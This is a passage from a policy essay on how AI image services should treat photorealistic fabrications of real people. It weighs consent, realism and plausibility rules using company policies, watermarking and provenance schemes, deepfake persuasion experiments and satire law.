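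The usual reply is to require consent only for intimate, degrading or commercial images, so that the nude would still need permission but the dragon would not. This works well for intimate images. The EU's legislators defended their ban as a justified limit on free expression partly because it is narrow, and satirists can still draw a cartoon of a naked politician. Commercial use is manageable too, because courts have long applied the right of publicity to advertisers who use a famous person's face without permission.

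"Degrading" is much harder to define. Good satire is often degrading on purpose, and if the word covers the Darth Vader image, Vale could veto it again. Meta's rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" had a related problem. The Oversight Board found the phrase unclear to ordinary users and recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual". That works for sexual images, where most people can guess that the subject would object, but using it to define "degrading" would make a consent rule circular. A workable version would limit "degrading" to sexual or bodily humiliation. It would cover the bikini edits and also Cavedon-Taylor's example of a candidate having sex with an animal.

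Even this version would miss some terrible cases. The Oversight Board mentions an 18-year-old in Pakistan whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after a doctored photograph of her with a man went viral. In most places people wouldn't call such a picture intimate or degrading, and it wasn't an advertisement.

She was not a politician, however, and the veto objection has little force for people without power, because criticising the government doesn't require fake photographs of them. A service could therefore require consent for every photorealistic fabrication of a private person, but only for intimate, humiliating or commercial ones of public figures. It would refuse some harmless requests, such as a birthday card that shows a friend on a dragon, because it usually can't check whether the friend agreed.

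For public figures, the narrower rule clearly settles scene D but not scene B. In scene B, Vale is fully dressed in the car park and the picture isn't used to sell anything, so a service concerned about the envelope needs some other reason to restrict it.

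## The case for judging realism, labels and use rather than the event

Under a format rule, a service can restrict the envelope scene because it looks like a photograph and people treat photographs as evidence. The service doesn't have to judge whether Senator Vale would engage in bribery. It limits how photographic its pictures of real people look, marks each file as AI-generated, and acts against users who use the pictures to do harm.

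That restraint is the main advantage. A service with a plausibility rule might refuse the envelope scene for Vale but draw it for a rival, Senator Oakes, because nobody would believe it of Oakes. Anyone who types both requests then learns which senator the company considers easier to suspect. A company that wants politicians of every party to trust it has good reason to avoid such judgments. Style is easier to defend as a test because it is visible in the picture and doesn't change when a scandal breaks.

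### OpenAI's change of March 2025

OpenAI has made a similar argument publicly. For its DALL·E models, it used technical measures intended to prevent all images of public figures. It loosened this policy in March 2025, when it introduced image generation in GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). According to the passage quoted in Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI would not block images of adult public figures at launch, but would apply the safeguards it already used for edits to uploaded photographs, which covered violence, hateful imagery, instructions for illicit activities and erotic content. It would also try to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, and public figures could opt out. OpenAI said the change could help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

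Taken at face value, that passage allows both the dragon and the envelope but not the nude, so it doesn't distinguish A from B.

The fullest defence came from Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. Jang argued that staff can easily imagine a harmful use but rarely consider the jokes and ideas that a refusal prevents. Jang also wrote that OpenAI would let anyone its models can depict opt out, rather than decide which public figures are "important enough" to protect.

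Neither remark is about believable events, but the first extends to them easily. If lab employees shouldn't decide which jokes are worth making, they shouldn't decide which crimes a senator could plausibly commit either. But Jang also wanted to prevent "real-world harm", and the harm a fabrication does depends largely on what it shows, so someone at the company still has to judge the content.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that OpenAI may have had other motives. Grok 3, from OpenAI's competitor xAI, put almost no limits on images, and AI companies faced political pressure to moderate less. Both accounts could be true, and a company can adopt a good policy for commercial reasons.

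OpenAI's written rules were always less consistent than Jang's argument. By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited edits to pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but it kept the opt-out for public figures drawn from a text prompt. So a user who typed a description of scene B needed no permission from Vale, but a user who uploaded a photo of Vale and added the envelope did, even though the two pictures might look identical. In October, after the complaint about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., the company moved further towards consent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes its statement that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness.

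### What six companies' rules turn on

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit using someone's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule combines consent with deception and mentions realism in passing. The policies separately ban defamation, non-consensual intimate content and political campaigning.

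The limits on impersonation in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) depend on intent and disclosure. Users may not impersonate anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which describe what the chatbot should avoid producing, have no clause on likenesses.

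The acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person", sexual alterations of real people, and showing anyone in a defamatory way or "in a false light". In American privacy law, false light means publicity that gives a seriously offensive false impression of someone. Scene B would probably break this rule if users passed it off as real.

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are broader. They forbid images of real people that "could be used to" harass, abuse, defame or otherwise harm, as well as images meant to deceive, images for political campaigns, and "offensive or inflammatory" images of public figures. The last ban could exclude much satire. Adobe (2026) prohibits deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm, impersonation, and violations of privacy or publicity rights. It has no general ban on likenesses, but in 2024 Firefly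 refused to generate even an emoji with Trump's hair, so a company's filters can be much stricter than its written policy.

Meta's general terms ban sharing anything misleading, according to a copy kept by the tracker ConductAtlas, *Meta Terms of Service* (2026). A narrower rule, which Fisher, Howard and Kira quoted in *Moderating Synthetic Content* (2024), lets Meta label a photorealistic image, or reject it as an advertisement, if it carries "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter. That rule applies to sharing images. For making them, Meta has experimented with rules about identity and consent. Under its verification terms, Meta (2025) compares the photos users supply to generate pictures of themselves with live photos they took at setup. But in July 2026 it also let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into AI images unless that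 person had opted out, and it didn't notify the account holders, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature within days, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026).

| | Deception | Realism | Consent | Who the person is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | anything that could confuse authenticity | named as an example | yes, where authenticity is in doubt | no |
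| Google | impersonation meant to deceive, without disclosure | no | for intimate images | no |
| SpaceXSI | deceptive impersonation, false light | no | through privacy and publicity rights | no |
| Meta | high risk of deceiving the public | photorealistic images | opt-out, since withdrawn | face check for pictures of oneself |
| Midjourney | any attempt to deceive | no | no | offensive images of public figures |
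| Adobe | deception that could cause harm | no | through privacy and publicity rights | no |

None of these texts mentions plausibility, but all six companies prohibit deception, and it is hard to apply that prohibition to a request without considering the event. An unlabelled photorealistic picture of Vale on a dragon could hardly "confuse authenticity", while the envelope picture easily could. Someone applying OpenAI's clause conscientiously would therefore allow A and restrict B, as a plausibility rule would. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 also suggests that the event matters. It lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things OpenAI's safeguards should catch, and nobody can tell from a picture's style whether it is compromising.

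A defender of the format rule can reply that a company should judge deception by what users do with a picture once they have it. That works for suspending accounts, but it doesn't help the software answer a request, because nobody has used the picture yet.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

Written policies don't reveal what the software does. In October 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes the results for five of them:

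- Grok allowed all fifteen.
- Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift.
- Google's Gemini had been among the strictest, but after an update that month it allowed realistic images of Joe Biden, Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo.
- ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York.
- Sora showed nobody whose "cameo" the user hadn't tagged.

Grok and Meta AI were both willing to draw Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but neither produced a good likeness. Refusals didn't reliably prevent deepfakes, since the detection company Reality Defender had managed to make them on Sora within a day of its release.

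The Tow Center changed the person and kept the event the same, so its test shows much more about identity than about plausibility. A rule based only on format would treat all fifteen people alike, because a photorealistic picture of Swift at a protest is just as photographic as one of Harris. Only Grok treated them alike, by allowing everything. ChatGPT's differing treatment of them might reflect opt-outs or just uneven filters. OpenAI did give a reason based on format for treating Sora more strictly than ChatGPT, saying that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raises concerns about likeness, misuse and deception.

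### How a picture carries its origin, and loses it

Labelling is the least burdensome part of the format rule for users, because the service can do most of it automatically. For example, a service that makes scene B can also label it.

1. The software adds the SynthID watermark by changing the picture's pixels very slightly, in a pattern that matching software can detect.
2. It writes the C2PA metadata, including the tool that made the file and any later edits.
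3. It computes a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. When the user posts the picture, the platform can read either mark and show a visible label.

If somebody alters the picture after the third step, the hash no longer matches, so the C2PA record exposes tampering as long as the record is still attached. A screenshot removes the record because it copies the pixels but not the metadata. Platforms can also strip metadata when they process an upload. Anyone can crop out a visible label or paint over it.

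Watermarks last longer because they're part of the pixels. Meta's invisible watermark survives cropping and screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive but Meta's use of Instagram photos raises* (2026). But only people who run the right detector can read a watermark, as the golf-course pictures of Trump showed. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* that OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Those tools could help an investigator who asked OpenAI, but not an ordinary viewer.

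A missing mark also proves nothing. The picture may be genuine, or it may come from a tool that adds no marks.

California's AI Transparency Act requires several of these practices of companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free public tool for checking whether their own system made or altered a file. Under a 2025 amendment, the law takes effect on 2 August 2026, and from 2027 large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users.

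The act has weaknesses in dealing with scene B. A user planning a smear won't choose the optional label. Each company's tool recognises only that company's output, so a suspicious viewer may have to try several. Small providers are exempt, and anyone who runs an open model at home and removes the marking code is exempt in practice. The platform duty is the most useful part because it brings the information to viewers who would never look for it.

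Critics object that labelling rules mostly burden honest people. Fisher and colleagues point out that users who don't want to comply will leave labels off and look for software without watermarks. A satirist who follows the rules must add a caption that spoils the joke, and a label on a photograph may make readers doubt the whole picture when the photographer only used AI to remove a lamp post. If labels become common, viewers might even trust an unlabelled fake more.

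But the burden depends on the kind of label. A hidden mark requires no work from the user and doesn't change the joke. It can also protect an honest satirist, who can point to it when somebody reposts the picture as news. People who mock their governments have reason to worry about privacy, but a mark can identify the tool without identifying its user, and California's law prohibits the public tools that check for marks from revealing personal data. Viewers also have an interest in knowing where an image came from, which Fisher and colleagues compare to wanting to know whether an essay disputing climate change came from an oil lobbyist or a climatologist.

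That reply works for hidden marks, which a service should add to every picture. Visible labels are harder to justify on every picture, but the case for them is strong when the picture is a photorealistic fabrication of a real person.

### Waiting for harmful use

The third part of the format rule, action against misuse, can go wrong even though it sounds the fairest because it punishes people for what they do. In 2023, Justin T. Brown, a video editor and political satirist, used Midjourney to make realistic pictures of Trump, Barack Obama, Biden and others cheating on their partners. He titled the series "AI will revolutionize the blackmail industry" and meant it as a warning. The pictures took a little over an hour to make. Midjourney banned him for them, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023).

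Under a rule based on use, Brown had a good defence, having never presented the pictures as real. But Dataconomy's *Midjourney bans a video editor over deepfake-esque content* (2023) reports that other people shared some of them without the explanation, and that Brown admitted it would be no surprise if some viewers believed them. So the company punished the person who had been open about the pictures, and the ban could not remove the copies. Under a plausibility rule, the model would have refused to make the pictures, which would have prevented the confusion but also the warning, which worked only because affairs are believable.

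Midjourney later stopped trying to judge political uses one at a time. Early in 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate produced election disinformation, such as pictures of Biden sick in hospital and Trump in a jail cell, in 41% of its attempts with popular image generators and 65% of those with Midjourney. Weeks later, GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reported that Midjourney had blocked its journalist's request for a simple picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, which is about as harmless as political imagery gets. The company couldn't know what people would do with such pictures, so it restricted them by who was in them.

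### A cartoon of a bribe and a photograph of a dragon

Limits on photorealism avoid this problem because the service can check the style of a picture before releasing it. Under such a limit, the user who asked for scene B gets cartoon C, but the cartoon still conveys the accusation that Vale took a bribe.

A defender can distinguish an accusation from evidence. The user could make the same accusation in a sentence, and newspaper cartoonists have long drawn politicians with bags of money. Readers take such a drawing as the artist's opinion, whereas a photograph seems to prove that the event happened. On this view, a service can let people call Vale corrupt as long as it doesn't fabricate evidence that he is.

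This answer works well for scene B, where the damage comes from false belief, but poorly where the damage comes from contempt or humiliation. Fisher and colleagues discuss an AI image, posted during the conflict in Gaza, of a city destroyed by explosions in the shape of a Star of David. They argue that a cartoon version would also denigrate its target, though nobody would mistake it for a record of real events.

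Fisher and colleagues argue more broadly that social media platforms should act on the harm a post does and ignore whether AI made it. A skilled impressionist's fake audio of a politician can disrupt an election as badly as an AI's. Labels matter only because they can change the harm. Viewers may take a labelled fake for satire, which weakens the case for removing it. Like the Oversight Board, Fisher and colleagues think a label is not enough for an intimate deepfake. They add that a platform should remove a harmful post only if the person posting it also breached a duty, for instance by deceiving people deliberately or recklessly. Brown may have done nothing wrong by that standard.

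The argument transfers only partly to an image service. Everything the service makes is synthetic, so it can't use origin to distinguish between requests. It can use photorealism, which often affects harm. But if realism matters because it makes harm more likely, the service also has to consider what the harm would be, and that means considering the event shown. Fisher and colleagues therefore give some support to judging what a picture shows, but not to a rule based only on plausibility, since they count attacks that nobody believes.

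The line between realistic and unrealistic styles is also unclear. In October 2025 Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York released an AI-made advertisement that showed him driving a subway train and washing windows at a great height. CJR thought that anyone who spends time online would immediately recognize it as AI-made from its glossy look and unreal scenes. Voters who spend less time online might not have noticed.

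The biggest drawback of a limit on photorealism is that it blocks scene A. The service could offer the dragon as a painting, which would keep the political point, but much of the humour comes from making a ridiculous event look like a press photograph. Exempting photorealistic pictures of things that plainly couldn't happen would allow the scene, but that exemption is a plausibility test. It is safe only if people who see the dragon without its label still recognise it as invented.

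## Whether viewers doubt implausible fabrications, and whether doubt prevents harm

An image service that agrees to draw Senator Vale on a dragon assumes that viewers will doubt the scene because it is so unlikely, and that their doubt will protect Vale. The second assumption could be false even if the first is true, because people may think worse of someone after seeing a picture they know is fake.

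Most of the evidence on both claims comes from videos of people speaking, not from still images. The "implausible" fakes in these experiments usually show a politician saying something out of character, which is far easier to believe than a picture of a politician with a dragon.

### Speeches that do not fit the speaker

The Pelosi experiment tests the first claim most directly. In July 2022 Hameleers and colleagues divided 601 Americans among the three deepfakes and a genuine video of Pelosi. Of those who saw an implausible speech, 18.7% doubted that the video was authentic and another 20.5% were sure it was fake. For the plausible speech, the figures were 7.4% and 3.7%. The odds of a viewer questioning the video were about five times as high when the speech was implausible (95% confidence interval roughly 3.5 to 7.6). Whether the fake Pelosi attacked the Democrats or praised the Republicans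 made no substantial difference.

Implausibility therefore greatly reduces belief. But a service that allowed such fakes because it expected viewers to see through them would still be wrong about more than a third of the audience.

The result fits truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they see and hear unless something makes them suspicious. Pelosi turning on her own party gave viewers a reason for suspicion that her calling for unity did not. Among people who gave reasons for doubting the plausible version, 40% questioned her sincerity. They thought Pelosi had really given the speech but didn't mean it, and one wrote that she looked "like she was saying this under duress". Such doubt wouldn't protect Vale, because someone who finds a faked apology insincere still believes that Vale apologised, and presumably that there was something to apologise for.

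The same researchers had already run a similar experiment in the Netherlands (*They would never say anything like this!*, 2024). The 829 participants read or watched a politician's speech that was either authentic or forged to include a radical right-wing populist message. They struggled to tell the deepfake from a related authentic video. When they did doubt a fake, it was more likely because its message departed from reality than because of a technical glitch.

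A third experiment from the group, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), tested different degrees of deception on 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants again found a realistic deepfake with plausible content substantially more credible than ones with implausible content. People who did well on a cognitive reflection test, which measures how well someone resists a tempting wrong answer, rated the deepfakes as less credible. Wanting to be accurate seems to help less, since people in the Pelosi experiment who said they cared about accuracy were no better than others at telling the fakes from the genuine video.

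All three experiments depend on viewers knowing the politician. Hameleers and colleagues ask whether people would be worse at spotting an implausible fake speech if the speaker were less famous or had less consistent opinions. If so, implausibility would protect a national leader better than a town councillor.

### When the words are a weak clue

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, finding that people rely more on how a politician says something than on what the politician says. They used 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Some speeches matched the speaker's known views and others went against them.

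In the first experiment, 501 people judged whether speeches in different formats were real or fake. With only a transcript, they were right 57% of the time, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 64% for silent video, 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound. If implausible words revealed the fakes, people should have judged the transcripts much more accurately.

The two sets of findings are compatible if content is a strong clue only when it is far out of character. Groh and colleagues had 84 people rate how well each speech fitted the speaker's views, and the average scores for the matching and clashing speeches were less than half a standard deviation apart. Pelosi attacking the Democrats is probably much further out of character. In a later experiment, the fake that people misjudged most often had Trump professing his respect for women, which is much like things he has really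 said. For the many requests that are neither typical of a politician nor absurd, the event depicted may be little help to viewers in judging whether an image is real.

People are also less alert when nobody has asked them to look for fakes. In another of the experiments, 200 participants wrote down what came to mind after each item. They voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the genuine ones, and about 7.3% of the fake transcripts and 4.8% of the genuine ones. When Groh and colleagues asked other participants directly whether videos of the same kind were fake, those participants caught 72% of the fakes. Many people can therefore spot a fake when asked but don't think to question it otherwise, such as when they are scrolling through a feed.

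The 72% figure applies to fakes with synthetic voices. Participants caught 83% of comparable fakes in which an actor imitated the politician. The synthetic voices came from software available in 2023, so the clues that helped people most were already getting weaker.

### Still pictures offer fewer clues

A still picture has no voice or moving lips, so viewers can judge it by its visual flaws, who posted it, and how likely the event seems. As image models improve and flaws become rarer, the source and the plausibility of the event should matter more. That would make plausibility more important for photographs than for speeches, but this is an inference from the video research, and experiments on images have barely tested it.

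Those experiments give mixed results. Viewers in the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues were unsure about both the fake picture of Tyson and the genuine one of Trump in a safety vest, as expected if they were judging how odd the event was. But Guo and colleagues found no link between surprise and belief. Neither team showed the same politician in a likely, an unlikely and an impossible scene, all generated by one model. An experiment like that would test the first claim far better than more experiments with faked speeches.

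Even a perfect measure of credibility would not show whether doubt prevents harm. Weikmann et al. point out in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers have studied whether people can tell deepfakes from authentic material, but know little about how much misleading images change what people believe.

### A bribery confession that viewers knew was fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether disbelief protects the victim. Their video, which closely resembles scene B, appears to show secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar to taking a bribe.

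In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched one of three versions: a deepfake of the confession, an unaltered film of an actor delivering the same script, or a control version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Before the confession, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that this video was one. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. These are the averages for the two versions with an audible confession:

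| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29. Without a warning, the deepfake was about as damaging as the genuine confession. The specific warning reduced the damage by roughly three-fifths.

Some of that remainder could come from people who didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who did. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning said the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was still 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group, and 28 of the 52 cited what Carter said in the video to explain their verdict. In the third experiment's video, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Of the 30 viewers who had read the warning and knew the confession was fake, 15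 still relied on it.

A reasonable objection to these results is that Carter doesn't exist, and the participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whom they can call guilty while knowing an actor plays the part. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested it.

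The experiment also involves a plausible event. Local officials do sometimes take bribes, so a viewer can believe that the video is fake and still think Carter is probably corrupt. That reasoning doesn't work for the dragon picture, because a viewer who knows it is fake has no other reason to think Vale might ride a dragon. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against the format rule than against the plausibility rule. They suggest that labeling the envelope scene "AI-generated" would reduce the harm to Vale but not eliminate it, which is an argument for not making the scene at all.

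### Reputations over a week

The most relevant experiment on politicians whom viewers already know is *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers et al., 2026). *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the experiment worked. In 2021, more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands each watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. They answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that. The American deepfake showed Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue.

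Both speeches were wildly out of character, and viewers found them far less believable than the genuine ones, but their opinion of both politicians still fell. It fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand, perhaps because opponents' ratings were already low. The viewers' own political views did not change, so Americans who heard the fake Pelosi defend the riot did not come to see it more favorably.

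Right after the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its claims point by point. The fact-check made them believe the video even less but did nothing to restore the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect.

Petrova gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The average ratings may have fallen because people who disbelieved the video still thought less of Pelosi, or because a minority believed it and accounted for the whole drop. If 35% of Pelosi's supporters believed the video and rated her two points lower, the average would fall by 0.7 even if no one else changed their rating.

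The fact-check result favours the first explanation, because if belief were causing the damage, reducing belief should have repaired some of it. The effect of repetition also supports that explanation, since Americans who saw the fake twice thought even less of Pelosi without finding it any more believable. Cavedon-Taylor's worry that an unpleasant association can stick to a candidate whether or not anyone believes the picture looks well founded for speeches like these.

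However, the damage had largely faded in both countries by the end of the week. That is reassuring if Vale has months before an election, but much less so if the fake appears the day before. The experiment also left out the news coverage and arguments that would surround a fake released publicly, which could either correct the impression or keep reviving it.

Few other studies have looked for lasting effects. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and at least 13 of them measured effects immediately after exposure. The review found the evidence inconclusive on whether deepfakes are unusually persuasive, partly because many experiments did not compare them with false text or other media. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports on an Irish study that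 did make this comparison. Deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians they targeted, but not consistently more than the same misinformation in plain text.

### Why the less believable fake can do more damage

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with a rule that restricts plausible fabrications more than implausible ones. The implausible deepfakes in its experiment were less credible than the plausible one, yet they did more to undermine the politician. A service that took this result at face value would restrict implausible fabrications more.

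An out-of-character speech is often more offensive as well. Few people would hold a call for unity against Pelosi, but a fabricated speech in which she defends rioters is both harder to believe and much more likely to make people dislike her. When researchers make a speech less plausible by making it more extreme, they also make it more offensive, so the extra damage may come entirely from its offensiveness rather than its implausibility. In the expected-deception formula, the belief rate falls while the damage rises.

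A cleaner experiment would keep the accusation the same and change the person. Viewers could see the envelope scene with Vale, whom many people already suspect, or with Senator Oakes, whom nobody does. If the image harmed Oakes less than Vale, implausibility would be protecting Oakes. If it harmed Oakes as much, or more because Oakes had a better reputation to lose, the central assumption of the plausibility rule would be doubtful. Supporters reacted most strongly to the fakes of Pelosi and Buma, so the second outcome is a real possibility.

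The experiments suggest that an image of Vale at a satanic sacrifice can hurt Vale for some days, even among people who know it is false. The case for restricting it therefore doesn't depend on the few who would believe it. The same applies to any other scene that a service might allow only because it is implausible. The dragon image is neither believable nor insulting, so these findings give no reason to restrict it.

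### Repetition and absurd claims

A picture that nobody believes at first might gain believers as it spreads. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If the effect also applied to absurd scenes, a service that allowed the dragon because its belief rate was close to zero could see that rate rise as people saw the picture again.

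*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found that repetition raised perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17.

Repetition later had a much smaller effect when participants had judged whether a statement was true on first seeing it (0.10, and possibly zero) than when they had read it passively (0.47). An absurd picture may offer some protection in the same way, since a viewer who sees a senator on a dragon has probably decided that it is fake before looking any further, while nothing in the envelope scene prompts that decision.

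Signals that a claim is false also helped, on average reversing the effect so that people rated repeated claims as less true than new ones. The reversal came from stronger signals, such as telling people afterwards that a claim was false or attributing it to an unreliable source. Simple labels made no reliable difference, although Ye and colleagues had only five results on them.

Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes very implausible claims seem truer. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it did not reliably do so. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite others in which it did, but they add that the effect is smallest for claims at either end of the plausibility scale. Both could be right, because if nearly everyone is certain that a claim is false, repetition may shift their ratings too slightly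 for most studies to detect.

Bowes and Fazio's own experiment is a registered replication, so they fixed their main hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. An earlier study had found that repetition raised belief about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories. But people had found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with, so the gap could have come from plausibility rather than from any special resistance to conspiracy theories. Bowes and Fazio removed this difference in plausibility by pairing 36 conspiracy theories with 36 false trivia statements that people found equally plausible. The 296 participants first rated how interesting half the statements were, then rated the truth of all 72 on a scale from 1 to 6.

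Repetition raised the average for conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91, and for trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between these increases could easily have been due to chance, which suggests that the earlier contrast was largely due to plausibility. But the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. It had only a 41% chance of detecting one of the observed size.

An increase of 0.08 on a six-point scale is tiny, but it followed a single repetition, and the same person may see a popular image many times. The claims tested were also written statements rather than pictures. Within those limits, the research is fairly reassuring about the dragon scene and less so about the envelope scene. Repetition increases belief most for claims of middling plausibility, and a bribe is one of these for anyone who has no firm view of Vale. If repetition affects pictures in the same way, the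 difference in belief between the two scenes should grow as they spread, which is a point in favour of the plausibility rule.

### Genuine recordings that people reject

Doubt also does harm, because people sometimes doubt things that really happened. Rini worried about the advantage this gives to liars, which is known as the *liar's dividend*.

Clark and Lewandowsky told some viewers that the genuine video of Carter's confession was a deepfake. Without a warning, 89.7% of viewers judged Carter guilty after watching it. With the false warning, 65.8% did, a relative drop of about a quarter. The drop was smaller in the experiment with the vegan influencer and may have been due to chance.

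The general warning also did harm. It lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49 but didn't make viewers more likely to say the video was fake. They seem to have become warier of what they saw without reaching a conclusion about it. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

Viewers who use plausibility as a check will also reject some true but surprising events. In experiments by Groh and colleagues, the genuine clip that people most often mistook for a fake was an open-microphone recording of Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then president of Russia. A plausibility rule could make this problem worse if it let services freely produce scenes that are out of character but possible, such as a pacifist senator posing with a rifle. Fallis's argument implies that such fakes would make a real photograph of the same scene weaker evidence.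 The rule is therefore safest when it exempts only events that could not happen, rather than all events that seem unlikely.

People often dismiss real material as fake in wartime. Ching and colleagues describe a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine in which this was the most common kind of misinformation involving deepfakes.

In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) examined how people in Sudan responded to one genuine recording and one fake during the war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, which began in April 2023. The genuine recording was a leaked conversation in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and others expressed views that embarrassed them. In July 2023, Ardol claimed on X that it was made with AI. Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked comments and found that 91.4% distrusted his claim, while 1.9% accepted it.

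The liar's dividend failed in this case partly because many commenters argued that AI could not produce the overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes, an argument that was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation. People might have believed the same claim from a more trusted politician, and Mohamed still considers the wrongful dismissal of genuine material a prominent problem in Sudan.

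The fake was an AI-generated recording of al-Burhan apparently discussing an attack on civilians, which an Israeli news presenter shared in March 2024. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. Only 10.3% of the reasons that Mohamed identified in the distrustful comments concerned AI, so the high level of distrust doesn't show that most commenters detected the fake. The largest group of reasons, 37%, were attacks on the presenter's reputation or motives. Another 16.4% came from people who believed the recording but were counted as distrustful because they objected to how the presenter had interpreted it, for example by arguing that the army had good reason to occupy the buildings.

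Popular comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and Mohamed's distrust label applied to the whole post, not just the recording, so neither percentage measures how many people believed the recordings. The comments do show that people judged the recordings largely by whom they already trusted, so how plausible a fabrication of a general at war seems depends on which side the viewer is on.

Members of the public in Sudan also made deepfakes, as sarcasm or to raise awareness. In one recording from March 2024, Hemedti and civilian political leaders appeared to reveal a conspiracy that supposedly preceded the war. It was openly described as AI-generated, but people later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it.

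## How satire exemptions work and where plausibility misjudges satire

Defenders of a plausibility rule can say that a picture of Senator Vale on a dragon is obviously a joke. American courts have long protected satirists on similar grounds, and lawmakers have built the idea into newer rules on AI media. But a plausibility test works badly for satire that people believe, and for images nobody believes that aren't satire.

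### The reader who could not be fooled

In November 1983 the magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement for Campari, a liqueur. Real Campari advertisements featured interviews with celebrities about their "first time", which turned out to mean the first time they drank it. In *Hustler*'s version, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. *Hustler* labeled the advertisement a parody not to be taken seriously, in small print at the bottom, and listed it as fiction in the table of contents.

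Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for distress over such a parody without showing that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Falwell couldn't show this because the jury had found that the parody stated no facts.

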